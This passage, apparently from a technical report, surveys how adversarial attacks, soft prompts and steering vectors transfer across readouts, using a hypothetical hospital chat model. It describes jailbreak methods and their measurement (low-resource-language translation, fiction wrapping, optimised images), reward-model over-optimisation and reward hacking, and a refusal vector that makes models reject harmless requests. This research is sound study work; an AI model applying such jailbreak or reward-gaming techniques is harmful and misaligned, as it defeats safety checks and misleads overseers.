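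They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". Many of these words appeared when the original model processed a false fact from the tag. In the trained model, about as few appeared for false facts as for true ones, both before and after reinforcement learning. The reward did not use the lens, so this is better evidence than the rate itself, but a model that had stopped checking whether statements in the tag are true could also produce this result.

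## What adversarial attacks show about transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network give the wrong answer. Most of the early research used image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An attack of this kind is an intervention optimised on one output of one model, and researchers have spent more than a decade measuring what else these attacks affect.

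### Fooling one classifier

In a targeted attack, the attacker takes an image x, picks a wrong label y\*, and looks for an altered image x\* that minimises

−log P(y\* | x\*) + λ d(x, x\*)

P is the classifier's probability for the label, d measures how much the image has changed, and λ sets the penalty for changing it. An untargeted attack only has to produce some wrong label. P is the trained readout, while other classifiers, photographs from other angles and a person's opinion of the picture can serve as held-out readouts. The comparison with the hospital's chat model is loose, because a second classifier is a different network, not another measurement of the same one.

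Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried untargeted and targeted attacks on five classifiers, using 100 photographs that all five had labelled correctly. Every altered image fooled the classifier it was made for. Errors from untargeted attacks transferred well, with the other classifiers labelling only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. After targeted attacks, the other classifiers rarely gave the chosen label, doing so at most 4% of the time.

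The transfer of untargeted attacks also depended on the size of the change. Very small changes fooled the attacked classifier but transferred poorly. The figures above come from larger changes, averaging about 23 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The effect of size fits the earlier linear model, in which a longer shift in the same direction moves both readouts further. But larger changes didn't help targeted attacks transfer.

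### Accidents or shared features

One explanation of adversarial examples is that each network picks up its own quirks, perhaps from its random starting point or from noise in its training data, and an attack exploits one of them. If so, the same attack would not affect a separately trained network.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose instead that attacks exploit real patterns in the data that help predict the label but are easy to alter and mean nothing to people. Networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns, so an attack on one can fool another. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is a function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if

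E[y f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature passes the first test and fails the second.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, until a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label. They then recorded that label as correct, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these photographs labelled 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing. Almost nothing but the alterations connected the photographs to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained real information that a network can use to recognise cats.

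Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that some of this information came from faint traces of robust features. These traces explained at least 23.5% of the accuracy in a version of the experiment where the new classifier was 88% accurate. Leakage is a less convincing explanation for the results of a second version, in which every category had a fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned to link the obvious features of a dog with "cat" would have failed on ordinary photographs, but the new classifier was still 43.7% accurate on them.

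Accidents exist as well. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a classifier f while keeping ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, correct, by minimising

L(f, x, y\*) + (1/10) Σ_i L(f_i, x, y)

where L is a classifier's loss for a label and y is the true one. The table compares these attacks with ordinary ones under the same limit on the change to each pixel. Its last column repeats the experiment with fixed wrong labels.

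| Attack | Success on the attacked classifier | Success on a newly trained classifier | Accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The two attacks have almost the same effect on the trained readout but completely different effects on the new classifier. Nakkiran concludes that the search method determines whether an attack exploits a shared feature or an accident of one model. Ilyas and colleagues agree in their reply that both kinds of attack exist. They add that a new classifier learned almost nothing from the attacks that failed to transfer, which supports their link between transfer and shared features.

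The two explanations predict different results on a new readout. An accident affects only readouts that depend on the same quirk, while changing a fragile feature affects every readout that uses it. If the hospital's soft prompt changes a pattern that the letter choice, the written replies and the urgency probe all use, all three will change, even if the pattern is a formal tone that has little to do with caution. As with the euphorics, transfer would be good evidence of a shared cause, but not of what that cause is.

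Fragile and meaningful features may also be less distinct than Ilyas and colleagues' definitions imply. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

### Several classifiers at once

Liu and colleagues expected that an image which fools several classifiers would be more likely to fool another. They replaced the single probability in the objective with a weighted average over k classifiers:

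−log(Σ_i α_i P_i(y\* | x\*)) + λ d(x, x\*)

The classifier weights α_i add up to 1. Each image was optimised on four of the five classifiers, with equal weights, and tested on the fifth.

| Classifier left out | Chosen label after attacks on one other classifier (best case) | Chosen label after attacks on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
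| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The pixel changes also grew, from about 23 to 30, but larger changes alone had not helped the attacks on single classifiers. The three ResNets have similar designs, so whenever Liu and colleagues left one out, the other two were still among the four they attacked. No other classifier in the set had a design close to that of VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, and the attacks transferred to those two less often. Scores on the attacked classifiers fell from 100% to between 63% and 99%, because a weighted average can be high even if one classifier in it isn't fooled.

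Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, was a more independent test because Liu and colleagues did not know its training data or categories. They judged its labels to be close to the target label for 18% of the images optimised on four classifiers, compared with 2% of those optimised on VGG-16 alone.

These are early results, and later attacks transferred much better. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reported that attacks optimised on four ordinary classifiers fooled eight defended ones 82% of the time on average. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reported an average success rate of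 over 98.6%. That average seems to cover seven classifiers, including the four used in the optimisation. If so, the rate on the other three averaged at least 96.7%. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) found that using several classifiers also helped attacks transfer to classifiers for other datasets, such as birds and cars.

### Many views of one object

An attack on a single picture can stop working when someone photographs the object from a different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore optimised over random views. If t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, the attacker maximises

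E_t[log P(y\* | t(x\*)) − λ d(t(x\*), t(x))]

Each step of the optimisation used new transformations, so a pattern that worked from only one angle contributed little. For three-dimensional objects, x was the colouring of the surface and t produced a picture of the object in a particular position.

In simulation, the classifier gave 200 adversarially coloured objects the chosen label in 83.4% of new random views on average. Athalye and colleagues then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier had recognised prints with their normal surfaces every time.

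| Printed object | Chosen label | Given the chosen label | Given another wrong label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The photographs are a better test than the simulated views because the simulation only approximated real lighting, cameras and printer colours. Many of the other wrong labels were related to the chosen one, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. This would be surprising if the surface had worked only through a quirk in one label's score.

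Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the object, and their method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. They used the same classifier throughout, so they tested transfer to new views but not to new networks. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle from dozens of views. Adding more views of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake, but a person looking at the turtle would have seen it.

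### From noise to recognisable pictures

Researchers also optimise images to learn what a neuron or group of neurons responds to. In this technique, called feature visualisation, they usually start with random noise and adjust the pixels to increase the neurons' activity. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that doing this without constraints usually produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, closely related to adversarial examples. The network responds strongly to this image, although nothing like it occurs in ordinary pictures.

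One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each optimisation step. Fine patterns that depend on the exact position of each pixel then stop working reliably, while larger shapes still work. Combined with penalties on fine detail, this produced images with recognisable textures, eyes and objects instead of noise.

Random transformations made feature visualisation images easier to recognise, but the printed turtle still looked like a turtle. This is probably because Athalye and colleagues' objective also penalised any visible departure from the original object. Feature visualisation has no such penalty, so the image can show whatever activates the neuron.

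A recognisable image can still give the wrong idea of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron, a single optimised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. It even responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Stronger constraints produce more realistic images, but make it harder to tell what came from the network and what from the constraint. Feature visualisation has since become widely used, and some researchers have warned against trusting its images just because they look intuitive.

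The choice of score also matters. According to *Feature Visualization*, the easiest way to raise a category's probability is often to make the alternatives less likely. Optimising the category's logit directly gave better images, although the reason is uncertain. The hospital's A/B score has the same weakness, since B's share rises if A's logit falls.

### When eight models are not enough

Optimising over more models doesn't always help an attack transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, on more than 40 models that take both pictures and text. They optimised images to make harmful replies more likely, then had Claude 3 Opus judge the models' replies to new requests.

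Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none of the other models tested, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with one of the eight. Transfer appeared only between near-identical models. When two models had the same starting weights and one had extra training data, an image made for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score of the model it was made for reached about 87.5%. Images also lost most of their effect on later versions of the same model as its training continued. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on eight close relatives of each target model, the images transferred almost completely to every target except one, which was trained in two stages instead of one.

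Within each attacked model, however, the effect carried over to a different measurement. The optimisation used the likelihood of prepared replies, while the judge scored replies that the model wrote itself to requests outside the training set. The euphoric images described earlier showed the same pattern, transferring across measurements within one model but hardly at all to other models.

### Why hidden states don't match

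In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute the contrast with image classifiers to where the change enters the network. An attack in data space alters inputs that every model receives in the same form, such as an image's pixels or a prompt's words, whereas an attack in representation space alters hidden states, which each model organises in its own way.

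The proof uses two networks that always give the same output. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its hidden state. The second has the hidden state Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q, so Q and Q⁻¹ cancel in the output. Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But adding a vector δ to the hidden state changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), which generally differ.

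If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most effective attack of a given length on the first network, the ratio of δ's effect on the second network to its effect on the first averages zero, with variance 1/H, where H is the number of values in a hidden state. When H is 4,096, the effect on the second network is typically about 1% as large as the effect on the first, and is equally likely to be in the intended direction or the opposite one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by random rotations, so this calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict its size.

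Adversarial changes to pixels transferred well between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to hidden states transferred much less, with the best results at the first layer tested. Optimising either kind of change on more classifiers made no clear difference to how well it transferred. Soft prompts had almost no effect when transferred between independently developed language models, but often worked fully between fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. The average cosine similarity between the models' hidden states, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

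On this account, pictures behave like changes to hidden states in many vision-language models. A trained connector converts the image encoder's output into vectors for the language model, and how it does this differs between models. Text attacks on the same family of models could transfer, though their success on new models ranged from 0% to 100%. The soft-prompt attacks also varied a lot between random seeds. Gupta and colleagues tested only vision-language models with a separate connector.

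The account applies directly to steering vectors, which change hidden states. A hospital that replaces its model will probably need to fit a new vector, though an old one might still work after light fine-tuning. The vector could still work on other readouts of the original model, because the letter choice and the written reply both depend on the same hidden states.

### When not refusing counts as success

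An attack can also seem to work because of how researchers measure success. Many studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the model's reply contained no refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that a reply can contain no refusal and still lack the useful information an attacker wants. When they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, the replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

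Their evaluator, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant reply with no specific or convincing content.

Souly and colleagues compared several evaluators with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.484 on average, whereas StrongREJECT, another of the evaluators, overrated them by 0.012. The phrase search's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who used it to choose the best attack would have tended to pick a poor one. StrongREJECT's ranking correlated at 0.85 with the human ranking.

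Part of the problem is that many jailbreaks make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to a model with no safety training left to overcome, and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that did most to prevent refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers. The attacks changed a real part of the behaviour, the willingness to reply, but made the replies less useful to the attacker. Some jailbreaks still produced useful answers, and choosing the best one for each request gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on three models. The models were therefore far from safe, even though the usual measurement exaggerated how well most of the attacks worked.

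Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when they scored replies by searching for refusal phrases. It had the lowest, 2.7%, when a Qwen3 model scored them using StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 of the replies and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

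An evaluator that sounds stricter doesn't always give a lower score. For an attack that wraps requests in fiction, the success rate was 0% according to a trained classifier and 37.3% according to the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings to settle such disagreements, and the original checks of StrongREJECT's accuracy used a different judge model.

They also sent Llama 2 the original requests without an attack, 100 times each. The phrase search counted at least one success for every request, and the Qwen3 judge counted at least one for half of them. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for unaltered requests over the same number of attempts.

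## Building a training objective from several readouts

Training on several readouts can help an intervention carry over to new ones, much as Liu and colleagues' attacks transferred better when optimised on several classifiers. But Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even when optimised on eight models, so the choice of readouts matters as well as their number.

### Saying what should change

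The hospital's engineers should first write down what they mean by caution. It could mean telling more patients to see a doctor, drafting fewer risky prescriptions, or asking more questions before answering. The definition also needs a limit, so that the model doesn't send every patient with a cold to the emergency department. A usable definition might be: "When symptoms could point to an emergency, the model urges the patient to get examined that day and drafts no prescription without a check. For minor complaints, it behaves as before."

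The engineers can then list candidate readouts by the route that produces each one, since readouts with the same route can share an artifact.

| Candidate readout | Route | How it could rise without more caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cautious letter | Logits of one token | The model favours a letter or a row |
| Likelihood of prepared cautious replies | Logits of many tokens, with teacher forcing | The model favours stock phrases |
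| Rating of written replies | Generated text, scored by another model | Replies get longer or more hesitant |
| Share of medication plans without risky drugs | Tool calls | The model uses its tools less |
| Urgency probe | Hidden states | The shift happens to lie along the probe's direction |

### Checking the readouts before any intervention

A readout is useful only if it gives similar results when the engineers repeat it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* separates errors caused by one question, such as confusing wording, from errors caused by the circumstances, such as a tired participant. Both tend to cancel out over many questions, so the engineers should score each readout on many patients, with several wordings.

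The model also has to be able to use the answer format. Before steering, Gao and colleagues asked their models questions with no scenario, such as "Which identifier means taboo?", nine times for each combination of model, lettering and set of symbols. They based their main estimates on the 62 of 72 combinations with at least eight correct answers. In another test, the nonsense words "dax" and "blicket" stood for the two answers. Two Llama 2 models decoded the words correctly only 71% and 75% of the time. No change in that readout might have meant only that the models couldn't follow the key, so Gao and colleagues didn't use it as evidence about written behaviour.

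The next check is whether the readouts agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to check this for psychological tests. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and arrange the correlations in a matrix. The hospital therefore needs a second trait that the same methods can measure, such as thoroughness. The table shows invented correlations across 200 patient cases.

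| | Caution, letter | Thoroughness, letter | Caution, reply | Thoroughness, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, letter | 0.90 | | | |
| Thoroughness, letter | 0.60 | 0.85 | | |
| Caution, reply | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Thoroughness, reply | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

As Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains, the diagonal holds estimates of each measurement's reliability, because its correlation with itself would always be 1. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts the framework to 56 AI benchmarks, takes three checks from it. Applied to the hospital's table, they give these results:

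- Measurements of the same trait should correlate strongly whatever the method. Here they reach only 0.35 for caution and 0.30 for thoroughness.
- Measurements of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits. They do when the methods differ (0.35 and 0.30 against 0.20 and 0.15), but not when different traits share a method (0.60 and 0.45).
- Different traits measured by the same method shouldn't correlate more than expected. A correlation of 0.60 between two letter scores is suspicious unless cautious answers really are more thorough.

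Noise explains little of the low agreement on caution, since correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.35 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.41. The format seems to affect the scores more than the trait does, so the engineers would be unwise to train mainly on letters.

Poor agreement in the matrix can expose a bad readout, but good agreement would be less informative. As the earlier linear model showed, readouts that correlate strongly on ordinary inputs can still diverge under optimisation.

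### Dividing the readouts

The engineers should assign each readout to training, selection or testing before they fit the intervention. They fit the intervention to the training readouts, use the selection readouts to choose settings such as the layer and the strength, and don't use the test readouts until the intervention is finished.

Answer letters and the likelihood of prepared replies are convenient for training because gradient descent can use both directly. Ratings of written replies are suitable for choosing among candidate interventions, since the engineers need to generate text for only a few dozen of them. Tool calls are a good final test because the model produces them by a different route from the training readouts, and because a bad prescription can hurt someone. Doctors' ratings of whole conversations would be another good final test.

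The scorers should differ too. Contreras used human ratings as the main criterion because AI judges produce the same kind of text as the models they rate, and may share those models' biases. Contreras never used an AI judge to rate a model from the judge's own provider. If the hospital selects interventions with one AI judge, using a second judge from the same family makes for a weak final test.

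The engineers also need to divide the patients and the wordings. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about cities, people and other things, provides one split that tests on new entities and another that tests on new prompt templates. Both splits use half of the items for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. Dividing the data this way guards against overfitting to the inputs but not against artifacts.

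### What each extra readout adds

The linear model can show how much an extra training readout helps. As before, every readout has a weight of 1 on the shared direction u and a weight of 3 on a private direction of its own. The engineers now want to raise k readouts by 10 each. The shortest shift moves the hidden state by a along u and by b along each of the k private directions, so they minimise

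a² + kb², subject to a + 3b = 10

The solution has b = 3a/k, which gives

a = 10k / (k + 9)

An unseen readout responds to u but to none of the trained private directions, so its gain is also a. With one trained readout, the unseen readout gains 1. With two, the shift turns from u + 3p_1 towards 2u + 3p_1 + 3p_2, and the unseen readout gains 1.8. Moving along u raises every trained readout, while moving along a private direction raises only one, so the advantage of moving along u increases with k.

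This assumes that the trained readouts have nothing in common except the behaviour. Suppose instead that they are all letter tests, and that each also responds with a weight of 2 to a direction f that favours the letter B. Written replies don't respond to f. The shortest shift now moves by c along f as well, with a + 2c + 3b = 10. Its solution has c = 2a and

a = 10k / (5k + 9)

| Trained readouts | Gain in an unseen reply rating, if the trained readouts share only the behaviour | Gain if they also share a format channel |
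|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| 81 | 9.00 | 1.96 |

The written replies never gain more than 2, however many letter tests the engineers add. One letter test and two readouts that don't respond to f would give a gain of 2.30. The variety of readouts therefore matters more than their number, which fits the finding that varied synthetic documents implanted a fact more deeply than paraphrases did.

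The same calculation shows why a test readout should use a route that the training readouts did not. After training on nine letter tests, a tenth letter test that also responds to f would gain a + 2c, or 8.3. The engineers would probably call that a success, even though the written replies had gained only 1.7.

Swapping the letters in half of the tests also removes the channel here, just as it cancels most of the letter difference in an averaged vector. The weight on f is then 2 in one half and −2 in the other, so the shortest shift does not change f and the gain returns to 10k/(k + 9). Engineers can remove a channel this way only if they have thought of it.

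### Combining the losses

Before combining readouts, engineers have to put them on a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate. Afrin and Shihab (2026) do this for AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by converting each raw score s to (s − μ)/τ. They set the offset μ and scale τ separately for each judge, using data that they don't use for training, searching or the final evaluation. They warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them.

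If L_i(v) is the loss of vector v on readout i, the main ways of combining the losses are:

- A weighted sum, Σ_i w_i L_i(v), where the weights w_i say how much each readout counts.
- The worst case, max_i L_i(v), which puts all the pressure on the readout that is doing worst.
- Constraints, where the engineers minimise L_1(v) but accept only vectors with L_i(v) ≤ c_i for every other readout.
- Random sampling, E_f[L_f(v)], where each training step uses a random format f, much as some attacks on image classifiers use random views.

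Sampling formats at random has the same objective as a weighted sum over all of them. It lets the engineers cover thousands of wordings and letterings without computing every one at each step, but as with any average, a large gain on one format can hide a failure on another.

Suppose the hospital has two candidate vectors and wants a gain of 10 in each of three readouts. Vector P raises the letter score by 18 and the reply rating by 9 but doesn't change the tool calls. Vector Q raises all three by 7.

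| Rule | P (18, 9, 0) | Q (7, 7, 7) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 9.0 | 7.0 | P |
| Average, counting no gain above 10 | 6.3 | 7.0 | Q |
| Lowest gain | 0.0 | 7.0 | Q |
| Average minus standard deviation | 1.7 | 7.0 | Q |
| Average, if every readout gains at least 5 | Rejected | 7.0 | Q |

The plain average selects a vector that would leave the model's prescriptions unchanged. Giving tool calls more weight would change the choice, but only if they counted nearly twice as much as each of the other readouts. Capping the gains is a simpler remedy. When training their vector against reward hacking, Meek and colleagues similarly ignored any example whose loss was already low enough.

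*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) similarly argues against averaging the scores of several learned judges. If one judge overrates a reply, a model can still exploit that judge to raise the mean. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the reply. The paper also tests an intermediate rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance between judges from their mean.

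Using the worst case has a serious drawback, though, because a single bad readout is enough to reject an intervention. Gao and colleagues' sycophancy vectors made written replies more sycophantic but didn't raise the A/B score, so the worst-case rule would have rejected them. During training, a readout that can't move would also receive all the optimization pressure, leaving none for the others. Constraints are probably the better choice when the engineers can say in advance how much each readout needs to change.

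Objectives built from several readouts usually also need a limit on the intervention's size, such as a fixed length for the vector v. This helps keep the text readable, but it doesn't favour the shared direction. A penalty on unwanted changes elsewhere is more useful, and what to protect should be chosen as carefully as what to change.

### Averaging over six letterings

Gao and colleagues tested the simplest version of this approach on their NormBank vectors, which had followed the old letters more than the meaning of the answers. They built one vector for each of the six ways of assigning A, B and C to "taboo", "normal" and "expected", and averaged them. The average was only 65% to 80% as long as the individual vectors, as expected if the letter differences partly cancelled. They rescaled it to the original vector's length and tested it on the same 108 combinations.

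The table gives the effect on the old identifier minus the effect on the intended meaning, so negative numbers are better.

| Model | Original vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| Average | 0.58 | −0.96 |

Meaning now outweighed the identifier in every model except Mistral, where the two were nearly equal. But with the original letters, the gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so an engineer who compared the two vectors on the original questions would have rejected the better one.

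The test isn't entirely independent, because it used the same six assignments of letters to answers that Gao and colleagues had averaged over. Answering with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" was a new readout, and the gain on it rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Some of that gain may still come from promoting the words themselves, as with the original vectors.

The averaged vector also didn't help the models tell contexts apart. Their accuracy at ranking pairs was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points lower than with random vectors, depending on the answer format. The experiment shows that averaging can remove a known format channel. It doesn't show whether the averaged vector affects written replies, because Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

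### Scorers that make the same mistakes

Much of the other evidence on combining scores comes from reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply they would prefer. Developers then optimise a language model for high scores from the reward model. If they optimise too far, the scores keep rising while the replies stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

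In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. Their accuracy on ordinary data hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time. Further optimisation against one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

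Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models to choose the best of several summaries. They used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those of the original language model.

| Scorer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that how much the ensemble members differed mattered more than how they were combined. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

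Ensembles of reward models didn't end over-optimisation, because every member made some of the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model for helpfulness, the share of its answers that contained lists rose from roughly 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Training for better summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes favourably, so no rule for combining their scores would have penalised them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that averaging removes independent errors, but that when the members share a bias, optimisation still leads to a model that suits the biased average.

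The choice of final judge also affected the conclusion. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, rated the replies as worse after further optimisation in more cases than the larger reward model did.

Afrin and Shihab put a number on how little correlated judges add. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

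J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In an audit of real reward models, four were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8. The limit works like the one on letter tests in the linear model. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistakes of that judge look like errors that all the others share.

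They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates polite replies by the same amount, the scores are the same as if polite replies really were that much better. Only outside evidence, such as a doctor's opinion or an answer that someone can check, can distinguish the two cases. So agreement between the hospital's readouts alone can't show that the model has become more cautious.

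In a further test, Afrin and Shihab had judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, and no other way of combining them was clearly better than the plain mean. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

These results differ from the hospital's example, where averaging led to the wrong choice. The reason may be that the members of a reward-model ensemble have the same task and similar training, so they seldom disagree as completely as a letter score and a tool call can. The rule for combining readouts is likely to matter more when the readouts are more varied.

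### What should stay the same

An objective can raise every readout of caution and still do damage if it doesn't penalise changes to things that should stay the same. For example, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of a hidden state that holds one attribute. For the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", DAS copies in part of the hidden state from a sentence about Tokyo, and trains its choice of that part so that the model answers "Asia". This objective doesn't penalise also copying Tokyo's language. Huang and colleagues added a term that penalises such unwanted changes.

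The multi-task version (MDAS) includes prompts about the other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". For an attribute A and m other attributes, its loss is

L = L_cause(A) + (1/m) Σ_{A\* ≠ A} L_iso(A\*)

L_cause is low when the target attribute changes as intended, and L_iso is low when another attribute keeps its value. Each score below is the average of the success rates on these two goals in Llama 2 7B.

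| Method | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The scores come from the layer that did best on the test data, so they may be slightly too high. The gain from the extra term was larger for new templates than for new entities. Some attributes remained entangled with every method. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and latitude and longitude changed together. The hospital could face the same problem if the model's caution is inseparable from its readiness to refuse. In that case, a better objective wouldn't help, and the engineers would have to decide whether they can accept both changes.

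Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, used a similar idea to repair steering vectors with side effects. One of their vectors was meant to make Qwen2.5-7B more willing to accept correction from its operators, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 28.7% to 45.0%. They trained a new vector v to imitate the old one, v_A, on harmless prompts and the unsteered model on harmful prompts:

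L(v) = |z_v(x_A) − z_{v_A}(x_A)|² + λ|z_v(x_B) − z_0(x_B)|²

Here z is the hidden state of the last token at a later layer, x_A is a harmless prompt, x_B is a harmful one, and z_0 comes from the unsteered model. After every step, v was rescaled to the length of v_A. With only 32 prompts of each kind, compliance with harmful requests fell below its original level, while the score for accepting correction stayed high.

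That score was the probability of an answer in multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected whether the new vector kept the letter preference but lost the willingness to accept correction, which might have happened. The evidence on harmful requests is better, because the training used hidden states and the test used written replies. But the test counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, which can exaggerate how harmful the replies are.

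Aravindan and colleagues also tried to repair a refusal vector that made the models reject harmless requests. They reversed the earlier roles, so the new vector imitated the refusal vector on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones.

| Model and steering | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
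| Qwen2.5-7B, OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

Qwen answered more harmless requests than it did before any steering, but it lost almost three quarters of the safety it had gained from the refusal vector, and Llama lost half. A weighted sum allows this kind of trade. If the hospital can't accept it, a constraint on harmful replies would be safer.

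A protected ability can also be part of the behaviour being trained. A 2026 proposal aims to improve models' functional welfare, meaning the behaviour that reflects how well things are going for a model relative to its goals. It requires an intervention to move several channels together, such as the sentiment of the model's text, its confidence and its refusals of harmless requests, and to leave the model able to register that it is failing.

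The two requirements can conflict. If researchers trained a model's hidden states during failed tasks to resemble those during successful ones, sentiment and confidence would probably both improve, but the model might no longer notice its failures. The proposal is instead to train a model on synthetic documents that teach a resilient attitude to failure, then compare it with an untreated model while steering both towards low welfare. A separate test would check whether the models can still monitor their progress. This is so far only a plan, but a separate test of this kind is a good idea for other behaviours too.

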